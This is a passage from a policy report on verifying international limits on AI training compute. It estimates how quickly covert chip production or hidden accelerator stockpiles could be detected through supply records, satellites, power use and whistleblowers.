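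Purchase records are the weakest of these methods in a very large fab. A breakout line of 4,000 wafers a month would add only about 1% to TSMC's output on its 3- and 5-nanometre processes, and TSMC's use of gases and chemicals could vary by that much for ordinary reasons. The records would be far more revealing for a site that claimed to make no chips.

Checks at the gate worked for missiles, but chips are much easier to carry out of a factory. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors outside a factory could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Reaching the strictest training limit takes about 144 B300s. At ten accelerators per wafer, their logic would fit on 15 wafers, and a standard carrying case holds 25.

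*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates fab inspections, including cameras, inventory audits and staff interviews, as highly feasible within a year. It rates tracking raw materials and parts as less feasible, says this might take one to three years, and adds that raw materials are probably not specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking. It also proposes a register of production sites and a documented chain of custody for components. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests similar cross-checks for data centres, where suppliers' private records could reveal undeclared sites.

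Proposals for AI agreements have focused more on chips than on the fabs that make them. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track chip production, but only three include fab inspections.

### Whistleblowers

Five of the eight would protect whistleblowers. The nuclear record suggests that, for finding secret sites, tips matter more than any routine procedure. Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency started investigating mainly or entirely because intelligence services had told it where to look. In Iraq, it was using special powers granted after the Gulf War. The agency's ordinary procedures did not provide the first lead in any of the four states, although almost all the cases date from before the states had accepted stronger inspection rules.

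The chance of a tip depends mostly on how many people know. If each of n people independently has a chance q of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)^n

A line of 4,000 wafers a month needs about 320 workers. If each worker's chance of giving a tip within a year, q, is 0.5% (an invented figure), the chance of at least one tip within a year is 80%, and the average wait for the first is about seven and a half months. If only 50 of the workers know what the line is making, the chance falls to 22% and the average wait rises to four years.

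A violator would try to keep most of the staff ignorant. That is fairly easy in a fab, where a technician may handle sealed cases of wafers without knowing which chip is on them. It is much harder in a packaging plant, because anyone who sees HBM stacks beside a large logic die can tell the product is an accelerator. Rewards and protection for whistleblowers would probably achieve most if aimed at packaging and memory workers.

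The formula also assumes that people decide independently. In a state that punishes informers' families, one threat can silence everyone at once. Still, people who knew of China's secret EUV project talked to Reuters. Inspectors would need to check any tip, since an angry employee can invent one, but an inspection would settle most cases quickly.

### Is the supply chain too narrow to hide in?

Scher and colleagues think such a concentrated supply chain would be fairly easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. They add that a finished AI chip is easy to tell from a phone chip by its large HBM capacity and its circuits for multiplying matrices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that building a covert supply chain "appears very difficult", and that whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one.

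These arguments are convincing for a supply chain built in secret from nothing, but less so for known plants that make more than they declare. China is the hardest case, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge its emerging domestic supply chain as a caveat. A version of the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website makes the same argument about the narrow supply chain without mentioning China.

China's AI chip supply chain is still small. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the country, including chips it made itself. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. But a violator could reach a proposed limit without catching up with Nvidia. Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei shipped about 45,000 H100e a quarter in 2024. At that rate, it would have reached the strictest proposed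 limit in less than a day and the loosest in about 22 months.

The same figures are only rough estimates. Epoch AI lists the same Huawei shipments for every quarter of 2024, because Huawei does not publish the revenue data that would allow a better estimate. It calls its margins of error for these numbers "relatively unprincipled". If Huawei had doubled its output in one of those quarters, the estimates would not have shown it. Epoch AI can use quarterly accounts for Nvidia, but its range for H100 and H200 shipments in the third quarter of 2024 is still about 254,000 chips wide.

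Commercial secrecy limits what inspectors could do to tell a breakout from ordinary growth. Koopmanschap and Barten consider production controls technically sufficient today, but they leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which they say may limit the controls before technical problems do. They also do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. TSMC would not want Chinese inspectors studying its yields, and SMIC has at least as much reason to keep American inspectors away from production lines that export controls are meant to stop.

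Nuclear arms control shows that verification can succeed and still be slow. Baker notes that the United States publicly accused Russia of developing a banned missile about five years after development began. That was soon enough, because Russia needed another two years to finish testing. But a party restarting idle chip lines could have its first accelerators in well under a year.

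## Detecting the use of stockpiled accelerators

A party with finished accelerators in storage needs no fab, memory supplier or packaging plant, so most of the traces described so far never appear. It still needs a building, electricity, cooling and a network between the chips. If it prepared those before it hid the chips, it could start a prohibited training run within weeks. Outsiders would have to find the chips before anyone switched them on, or notice the heat and power use afterwards.

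### From storage to a running cluster

Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. But the AI company xAI said in September 2024 that it had built Colossus, its cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. Nvidia said training began 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived. xAI saved time by moving into an empty factory instead of building a new hall.

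xAI found electricity harder to get than floor space. In July 2024 the existing substation could supply 8 MW, and a planned one would supply 150 MW. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 150 MW, so 8 MW would have run only about 5,300 of them. xAI brought in gas turbines to fill the gap, and by April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at the site, which had permits for 15. A party that wanted to move as quickly as xAI would probably also need its own generators, which are easy to see from above.

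| Starting point | Time until the chips are running | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare ground | 18–30 months | Usual range for data centres |
| Empty factory, rushed | About 4 months | Colossus |
| Finished hall with power and cooling | 3 weeks to 2 months | Rough estimate from Colossus's 19 days |
| Chips already installed | Hours to days | Rough estimate |

A party could build the hall before a cap took effect and either fill it with ordinary servers or leave it empty. The lead time, L, would then be only weeks, and satellite images of the construction would show a lawful project.

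A party could also stockpile chips openly, declaring them and promising to leave them idle or use them only for permitted work. The largest known AI data centre by computing capacity, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. At 40% of its rated speed, it could perform 10^27 operations, the highest proposed training limit, in about 26 days. Inspectors at such a site would know of a breakout the day the operator expelled them, but other governments would have less than a month to respond.

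### How large a hidden stock might be

The best evidence comes from chips smuggled to China in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI made two estimates of how many accelerators had been smuggled into China, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). The first used evidence from the export side. Epoch added up alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100e, then reduced the total for false or exaggerated allegations and increased it for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. The second used evidence from the Chinese side. Epoch multiplied the number of grey-market vendors by the volume each one sold and added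 an allowance for buyers who bypassed the vendors, which gave 700,000.

The two results agree fairly well, but both ranges are wide. Two cases account for about 90% of the alleged diversions, and prosecutors had not yet proved most of the allegations in court. Scaling up from these cases also depends on a guess about what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true rate were 10%, the export-side estimate would be two and a half times as large.

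Smuggled chips are hidden from the American government, but not necessarily from the Chinese one. Selling them is legal inside China, and they are spread among many buyers who presumably bought them to use. A government that wanted a secret reserve would have to collect them first. The figure therefore shows how many accelerators can get past a seller's controls rather than how many a state has in storage.

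Other estimates concern how much computing power a party could hide from a future agreement. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring, but adds that nobody knows. The AI Futures Project modelled a Chinese diversion effort that starts a year before a deal, with both sides acting competently. It estimates that China could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, so this range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The median is 1.5 million, not accounting for the chance that inspectors find the chips later.

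Koopmanschap and Barten use ownership records to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China in general. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper bound.

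| Estimate | Size | Days to perform 10^27 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute researcher, personal guess | 10,000–500,000 H100e | 2,900 down to 59 |
| AI Futures Project, model of a future diversion | 200,000–2.8 million H100e | 146 down to 10 |
| Epoch AI, smuggling to China through 2025 | 290,000–1.6 million H100e | 101 down to 18 |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, chips without a known owner | About 1 million chips | About 29, at one H100e per chip |

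The times assume that all the chips work on one run at 40% of their rated speed. Every stockpile in the table, except one at the bottom of the first range, could exceed the loosest limit within months.

The AI Futures Project's percentages may be too low. Smugglers moved about 3% of the world's stock into China in two years, more than twice the top of the project's range. The project assumes much stricter controls and only a year of preparation. The two figures are therefore compatible if the controls work, but export controls in 2024 and 2025 evidently did not work that well.

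### Tracing chips through sales records

Accelerators come from a few companies that know their customers, so an investigator can start with the number sold and look for the missing ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips by finding the giant data centres directly and tracing the rest through the records of Nvidia, TSMC and others. Public researchers have attributed 78% of frontier chips to specific companies. Governments should do considerably better because they could demand private records and inspect the sites, but no one has tested whether they could reach 98.5%.

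The smuggling cases show that comparing a buyer's purchases with its known facilities can reveal a discrepancy. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites covered only about 86,000. There may be an innocent explanation for the other 50,000 or so. In the largest indictment, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that did not have the capacity to store or use so many. Comparing the buyer's orders with its floor space and power supply would have exposed that mismatch early.

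Checks on delivery can also fail. One order of 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff, who wanted to check that the equipment was properly installed, but Epoch AI still lists those chips as allegedly diverted.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for tracking chips instead of data centres. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 of them, because the building would not stand out. A chip register would cover clusters of any size. But a register that starts on the first day of an agreement cannot include chips that a party has already removed from the records, and those chips are the most likely to be in a secret stockpile.

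### What satellites can find

Stored accelerators give off no heat, and their warehouse looks like any other from above. Satellites become useful when the holder prepares a data centre to run the chips, because they can see its cooling units, generators and substation. In China, however, Epoch AI notes that a building often covers the substation.

The cooling equipment shrinks with the cluster. The details below come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

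| Cluster | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100e | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | About 100 kW | Small packaged units on a 12-metre container | 43% of American commercial buildings |

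A cluster of 10,000 H100e fits in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building that small would look odd. A cluster of 1,000 H100e would not stand out in this way.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested this in 2025 with a program that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites are too few to show that small data centres are undetectable, because a program that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The result above 10 MW also does not show how often the program raises false alarms, which would matter a great deal in a search of a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold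 of 10,000 H100e rests on this single analysis, and that better methods or intelligence agencies might find smaller sites.

Recognising a data centre in a chosen image is also easier than finding one on a map. Epoch AI's public catalogue of large AI data centres covers sites with about 15% of the world's frontier chips. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that it may miss obscure sites below 100 MW, and that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it. The sites it misses could therefore be up to about 30 times as large as the largest one Clymer's program missed, even though most of their owners are not trying to hide them.

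Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e could be deliberately hidden, although they think hiding the larger size would be difficult. Scher and colleagues also consider sites above 100,000 H100e hard to hide, and expect governments to locate large data centres within days or weeks of an agreement.

### Imagery against company announcements

Two case studies by the Federation of American Scientists show what optical images add when the location is known. In October 2024 Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman. The first trace of the site was two fenced construction yards in an image from May 2024, five months before the announcement.

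On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed that workers had not finished the foundations. The steel was still nearing completion in late August. Khazna had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and in April it moved the end of the first phase to December 2026. An analyst who trusted the announcements would have expected the data centre more than a year too early. For a monitor, that mistake is safer than expecting it too late, since a party breaking a cap would want to look slower than it was.

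The federation's analyst used the images to estimate the power supply at Colossus, in Memphis. A third substation looked about the size of a 150 MW one, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity, which the utility's plans confirmed. Estimates based on the cooling equipment were much less precise, at 200 to 500 MW for a site with an expected capacity of 300 MW. At 1.5 kW per H100, that range corresponds to 130,000 to 330,000 chips.

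Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing power, argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips in a building or the power they use. The case studies mostly support this for finished sites. Analysts can track construction well with optical images, but once a data centre is complete, the images show little beyond parked cars. The federation also doubts that analysts could find even very large data centres from scratch with such images alone.

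Thermal images could show whether a data hall is running, as they can for a fab. In March 2026, SatVu launched a thermal satellite that can resolve details 3.5 metres across, enough to distinguish a roof from the chillers beside it. The federation recommends testing such images on data centres, so their value is still unproven.

The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026) recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation. This suggests their current methods leave gaps.

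### Electricity and the people on site

A cluster uses more electricity when it starts work, so power use is the most direct sign that someone is using a stockpile. The newest large sites need about 0.85 kW per H100e, judging by Colossus 2, and clusters of original H100s need about 1.5 kW. A stock of 325,000 H100e, enough to reach the loosest limit in 90 days, would therefore draw 280 to 490 MW. A grid operator would notice that much new demand.

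Smaller data centres are hard to distinguish from other industrial users, because smelters, paper mills and chip fabs also draw power steadily day and night. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of them drawing as much as 500 MW. The number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide is also uncertain, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325. They add that monitoring needs the utility's cooperation, and that a site with its own power plant would not appear in the utility's records. A party could also switch a data hall from permitted work to prohibited training with little change in its electricity use.

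A large secret training run would need technicians on site throughout, and any of them could reveal it. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 325,000 H100s would have one about every nine minutes. Software can handle many of these by restarting the job, and newer systems may be more reliable. But as Teague and colleagues point out, technicians still have to reseat connectors, clean optical fibres and replace failed parts.

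The crew would be much smaller than a fab's staff, and a party could choose its members for loyalty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still expects whistleblower programmes to be useful if a party spreads training over many small clusters, which would weaken inspections and satellite searches. Baker and colleagues also suggest comparing the records of companies that supply specialised data-centre parts other than chips. Using more sites requires more buildings and deliveries, and more people would know something about the activity, even if each site is inconspicuous.

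### How a stock ages

There are few good figures on how quickly accelerators wear out. Meta's record gives a rough upper limit. If each of the 419 interruptions had destroyed one chip, the cluster would have lost 2.6% of its chips in 54 days, or about 17% a year. The true rate must be well below that, because many interruptions had other causes. Chips that sit switched off in dry storage should last much longer. Microsoft sealed 864 ordinary servers in a nitrogen-filled capsule on the seabed in 2018, and fewer than 1% of them failed in two years.

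Better algorithms would more than make up for hardware failures. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a stock that loses 17% of its chips annually still becomes about 2.5 times as useful each year (0.83 × 3). The stock would become less useful only if algorithms improved by less than about 20% a year.

Old chips have one drawback for the party hiding them, because they need more electricity, and so more cooling, for the same work. A stock of H100s would draw nearly twice as much power as an equivalent stock of the newest accelerators.

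### Before, during or after use

While the chips are in storage, an investigator can find them only through records, inspections or informants. The search might take years, but the investigator has that time as long as nobody uses the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if an agreement tracks all new chips successfully, governments need to search for hidden ones only once, at the start. Investigators get a second chance to detect the chips when someone fits out a building to run them. That chance would last about four months at Colossus's pace, but it could be as short as three weeks in a hall that was ready in advance.

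A run can be caught in progress only if it lasts longer than detection takes. If a thermal satellite photographs every suspect site once a month and analysts take another month to confirm what they see, they would confirm a run on day 45 on average. A stock of 660,000 H100e would have reached 10^27 operations on day 44. With 100,000 H100e, the run would take nearly ten months, leaving about eight months to respond.

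Under a loose limit, a violator would need a large site to finish training in weeks, and large sites are hard to hide. A site of 10,000 H100e might escape satellite detection altogether but would need eight years to reach 10^27 operations. Training across many small sites would make detection harder, although slow connections between them would slow the training somewhat. Under the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 operations, a violator would not need a large site. The same 10,000 H100e would reach the limit in three days, and a monthly satellite image would have only about a one in ten chance of being taken during that time.

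Outsiders may learn of a training run only when its product appears. In February 2026 Fortune's *How One AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) cited an American official who said the government believed the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V4 model on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, probably in violation of export controls. The government believed DeepSeek kept the accelerators at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but was unsure how the company had obtained them. The government may have known about the site earlier than it said, but the public heard of it only after the training. Disclosure was also slow in the Supermicro case, where American officials put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the allegations public.

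A party that exceeds a numerical limit may still be far from a decisive advantage. Astral Codex Ten reports that, by the AI Futures Project's calculation, a party with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The project also estimates a chance of about 10% that a covert effort would surpass top human experts before 2040 without being detected. If these estimates are right, monitors who missed the first prohibited run would still have years to find the chips. The estimate depends on how much algorithmic progress leaks to the covert effort, and the AI Futures Project says it is very uncertain about this part of its work.

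## Months of warning compared

A party with hidden accelerators can have them running within weeks, while one that builds a new fab waits more than two years for its first accelerator. The closest published estimates cover these lead times but not how much warning outsiders would get. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a forecasting paper, estimates that Google would need weeks to months to order and install about 1,000 accelerators. A customer that wanted an extra quarter's worth of production would have to negotiate with TSMC and wait for it to switch lines over. Ten million accelerators would take three to five years, because TSMC would have to build new fabs.

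The warning times below are this report's own estimates. Each is the lead time (L) minus both the delay before the first visible trace (s) and the detection lag (d).

### How fast a production line can switch

Two changes in American export policy show how long it takes to move chipmaking capacity. In April 2025 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, an accelerator designed for that market. Nvidia cancelled its orders and gave up its reserved production slots at TSMC, which reassigned them to other chips, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's H20 Production Faces Challenges* (2025). Three months later the US government was ready to allow sales again. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that restarting the supply chain would take nine months, according to Business Day's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (2025). Nine months fits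 the production time given earlier, six to eight months from blank wafers to finished accelerators, plus a short wait for a slot.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China. By the end of the month Nvidia had asked TSMC to make more of them, and work was due to start in the second quarter of 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025). The wait between the request and the start of work would be three to six months, and production would take another six to eight, for a total lead time of nine to 14 months.

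The first chips came much sooner. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) reports that Nvidia had about 250,000 new H200s by early March. A logic wafer takes three to four months to make and packaging takes two more, so most of those chips almost certainly began as dies or part-finished wafers that existed before the policy changed. This is a large, real example of the two-month route from stored components to accelerators. An H200 counts as one H100e, so 250,000 of them are about three-quarters of what a party would need to reach the loosest proposed training limit, 10^27 operations, in 90 days.

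Nvidia then moved the capacity again, giving the H200's slots to Vera Rubin, its next generation of accelerators, while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. In mid-March Huang announced that H200 production would restart. TSMC can switch between these chips because the processes used to make them share 85–90% of their tools. IFP notes that some inputs can be reassigned faster than others. The H200 and the newer B200 use the same eight-layer memory stacks, so Nvidia can move stacks from one chip to the other by itself. If the new chip needs a different stack, the memory makers have to change their production plans first.

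Journalists reported Nvidia's request at the end of December, so outsiders had about two months' notice of the early chips. But unlike Nvidia, which had little reason to hide its order, a party planning a breakout would have a strong reason to do so.

### Estimates for five cases

The first estimates are for a government agency with a standing team. The agency buys optical and thermal satellite images, follows trade data and company reports, and has some informants, but it cannot see suppliers' private records. All times are in months. "Sourced" means a figure comes from published durations or from their sums.

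| Case | Lead time (L) | First visible trace (s) | Detection lag (d) | Warning time (W) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New fab | 27–38 (sourced) | Site clearing, 0–1 (sourced) | 6–12 (assumed) | 14 to 32 |
| New packaging or HBM line | 11–20 (assumed) | Machine orders, 0–3 (sourced) | 2–4 (assumed) | 4 to 18 |
| Existing wafer capacity moved | 6–14 (sourced) | Extra HBM and substrate orders, 1–4 (assumed) | 2–4 (assumed) | −2 to 11 |
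| Idle line restarted | 6–10 (assumed) | Heat, deliveries or job advertisements, 0–1 (assumed) | 2–3 (assumed) | 2 to 8 |
| Stockpile switched on | 0 (assumed) to 4 (sourced) | New cooling equipment or heat, 0 (assumed) | 1–2 (assumed) | −2 to 3 |

A negative number means the accelerators are running before the agency understands what is happening. Each range in the last column runs from the shortest lead time with the slowest detection to the longest lead time with the fastest detection, so the true figure probably lies well inside it.

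The lead time for a new fab is the average recent construction time in Taiwan (the low end) or the United States (the high end), plus six to eight months to make the accelerators. For packaging and HBM, the low end is a packaging line in an existing cleanroom and the high end is a converted DRAM line. For moved capacity, the low end of six months assumes a state that controls the fab and orders the switch at once, and the high end of 14 months is the longest estimate for the H200. An idle line takes six months if its crew is still there and up to ten if the party has to rehire workers. Huang's nine months is a poor guide to an idle line because TSMC's lines were fully staffed and busy with other chips. A stockpile takes no time if the chips are already installed, and about four months if the party has to fit out an empty factory, as xAI did.

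### What drives each estimate

The width of each warning range is the sum of the widths of the three ranges used to calculate it, so the assumption with the widest range matters most.

| Case | Months of range due to L | Due to s | Due to d | What the lead time depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New fab | 11 | 1 | 6 | The country |
| New packaging or HBM line | 9 | 3 | 2 | Whether packaging or memory is in short supply |
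| Existing capacity moved | 8 | 3 | 2 | Whether the party controls the fab |
| Idle line restarted | 4 | 1 | 1 | Whether the crew has stayed |
| Stockpile switched on | 4 | 0 | 1 | Whether a hall with power is ready |

Lead time is the largest source of uncertainty in every case, and for a new fab it could be longer than the table allows. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts construction alone at two to four years and sometimes more. A four-year construction time would raise the top of the warning range from 32 months to 50.

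Current shortages would also lengthen the lead time for packaging lines. In October 2026 Nvidia announced billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts. According to Uko's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (2026), the extra supply will arrive from 2027 through 2028, which is two to 26 months after the announcement. Buyers of some machines for making substrates face waits of about 30 months, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Stretches FC-BGA Equipment Lead Times to 30 Months* (2026). Some of these buyers sign letters of intent and pay deposits before placing a formal order, which gives the machine maker an even earlier sign of expansion. The estimates exclude these queues because a compute cap would probably shorten them.

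How much warning moved capacity gives depends heavily on who is asking for it, and also on the state of the market. CNAS notes that TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. A government that could give orders to a fab would not have to wait its turn. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025, when a customer could presumably have got more wafers quickly, and at around 100% by the end of that year.

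The idle-line estimate is the least certain of the production cases. Machines that have been idle for years may need repairs and requalification, which could add several months to both the lead time and the warning. A fab running at half speed already has its crew and a working cleanroom, so its warning time would be shorter, closer to that for moved capacity.

The detection lags in the table are guesses, since there has never been a production breakout. Daley proposes short rounds of tests in which agencies, chipmakers and independent scientists would measure what a monitoring system can detect, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Even one such test, in which one team tried to hide a restarted production line from another, would be better evidence than the assumed lags.

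### Public sources and supplier declarations

An observer with only public sources would be slower than the agency. At Huawei's Guanlan sites, public sources lagged by somewhere between eight and 40 months.

With supplier declarations, an inspectorate would get monthly reports from the makers of chipmaking machines, HBM, substrates and process chemicals. The delay before the first trace would then be at most a month, and analysis might take one or two more. In the table, "delay" is the sum of s and d. Only the public delay for a new fab comes from a source, and the other delays are assumed.

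| Case | Delay, public sources | Warning, public sources | Delay, declarations | Warning, declarations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New fab | 8–41 | −14 to 30 | 1–3 | 24 to 37 |
| New packaging or HBM line | 3–15 | −4 to 17 | 1–3 | 8 to 19 |
| Existing capacity moved | 6–15 | −9 to 8 | 1–3 | 3 to 13 |
| Idle line restarted | 3–12 | −6 to 7 | 1–3 | 3 to 9 |
| Stockpile switched on | 3–12 | −12 to 1 | 1–2 | −2 to 3 |

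Public sources cannot guarantee any warning, even of a new fab. Compared with the agency's estimates, declarations add ten months to the worst-case warning for a new fab and five months for moved capacity. They add only one month for restarting an idle line, which the agency would already notice quickly if the whole plant had been shut down.

Declarations add no warning when a party switches on a stockpile, because the suppliers delivered everything in it before the first report was due. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, likewise concludes that tracking new production is much easier than tracking chips already sold.

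These gains also depend on suppliers that the violator does not control. The figures for declarations would roughly apply to an American surge. But in a Chinese surge based on domestic suppliers, the inspectorate could receive false reports or none, and it would then have to rely on satellites and informants again.

### How the quantities compare

A surge matters more as its output accumulates, which takes time. Suppose one party has hidden 1.5 million H100e, the AI Futures Project's median estimate for a Chinese diversion, and another starts a surge that adds 100,000 H100e a month. The first party can use its stock almost at once, while the second needs the surge's lead time plus 15 months of output to match it.

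A surge of that size is realistic. It equals about 44,000 of Nvidia's B300 accelerators a month, or the logic dies from about 4,400 wafers. Other rates are realistic too. IFP estimates that a million H200s would have about four times the computing power China could manufacture in 2026, which implies a Chinese output of roughly 20,000 H100e a month. Broadcom alone shipped about 670,000 a month in the third quarter of 2026.

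| Hidden stock (H100e) | Months to match it at 20,000 a month | At 100,000 a month | At 670,000 a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 290,000 | 15 | 3 | Less than 1 |
| 660,000 | 33 | 7 | 1 |
| 1.5 million | 75 | 15 | 2 |
| 2.8 million | 140 | 28 | 4 |

The first two stocks are the low end and the median of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled to China, and the last is the top of the AI Futures Project's range. A hidden stock matters most to a party that can produce few chips itself. It could equal six years of China's domestic output at the 2026 rate, while an American company with access to TSMC could replace it in a few months.

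Matching the number of chips is also easier than matching the work they do. If a stock of S chips and a surge of r chips a month start running on the same day, the stock has done S × t chip-months of work after t months. The surge has done only r × t²/2, because on average its chips have been running for half that time. The two are equal when

t = 2S / r

In the main example that is 30 months, twice as long as it takes to match the number of chips.

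The same reasoning shows how soon a surge could complete a prohibited run. At 40% of its rated speed, one H100e performs about 10^21 operations a month, so 10^27 operations take about 975,000 H100e-months. If the party adds each new accelerator to the run as it arrives, the run takes

t = √(2 × 975,000 / r)

months from the first extra chip. That is about ten months at 20,000 H100e a month, 4.4 months at 100,000 and 1.7 months at 670,000. The hidden stock of 1.5 million needs 20 days. Under the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 operations, even the surge of 100,000 a month needs only about four days.

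Shifting wafer capacity to AI chips has a limit that the other production routes lack. IFP cites a forecast that AI chips will take about 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Giving them the rest would raise their supply by two-thirds in 2026 but by only a sixth in 2027. The remaining 14% would still be many wafers. The low end of forecasts for the end of 2026 is 140,000 of these wafers a month, and 14% of that is almost 20,000, more than four times what the surge in the example needs. A cap that shifted fabs back to phone chips would raise the limit again.

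### A stockpile followed by new production

A party can do both. Huawei relied on its 2.9 million TSMC-made dies in 2024 and 2025 while SMIC struggled to increase production. SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei would have made far fewer accelerators without this "die bank". The dies still needed memory and packaging, so a stock of finished accelerators would cover such a shortfall even better.

Suppose a party restarts an idle production line on the day it begins a prohibited run on its hidden chips. New accelerators arrive from the eighth month at 100,000 H100e a month, and the party adds all of them to that run.

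| Hidden stock (H100e) | Months to 10^27 operations, stock alone | Stock and new production |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 12.4 |
| 50,000 | 19.5 | 10.9 |
| 100,000 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| 325,000 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 million | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A party with a stock above about 122,000 H100e would finish the run before the restarted line delivered its first chip. Even perfect monitoring of production would then give no useful warning of the first violation, unless the party had started production early.

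A party with a hidden stock of chips might well start a production surge before revealing the stock, since it would want the new chips to arrive soon afterwards. Outsiders would then see the surge while the stock was still in storage. A public accusation at that point could prompt the party to switch on 1.5 million H100e and finish in 20 days. A quiet search for hidden chips and for empty halls with unusually large power supplies would be a better first response than sanctions.

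Production signals are more valuable if a violator needs far more than one run to gain a decisive advantage. Astral Codex Ten describes a hidden stock of 1.5% of the world's computing power, which is about three million H100e on the AI Futures Project's figures. A surge of 100,000 H100e a month would take 30 months to double that stock, while a surge at Broadcom's rate would take less than five. Outsiders who had missed the stock could still see the expansion that made it more dangerous.

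Chips in permitted use can also serve as a stockpile. *Additional research for Plan A* reports Tom Davidson's criticism that the plan's large amount of regulated computing power is "dry tinder", because parties could quickly redirect it if the agreement broke down. A party that had declared ten million H100e would not need a secret stockpile to cover the months before new production arrived.

### Which cases leave time to respond

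The earlier example assumed a response time of nine months. Under the loosest training limit, with a surge of 100,000 H100e a month, the run finishes 4.4 months after the first extra chips, so outsiders need about five months of warning before those chips. Under the strictest limit, they need the full nine months of warning.

| Case | Loosest limit, agency | Loosest limit, declarations | Strictest limit, declarations |
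| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New fab | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New packaging or HBM line | Almost always | Yes | Almost always |
| Existing capacity moved | Sometimes | Usually | Sometimes |
| Idle line restarted | Sometimes | Usually | Barely, at best |
| Stockpile of 1.5 million H100e | No | No | No |

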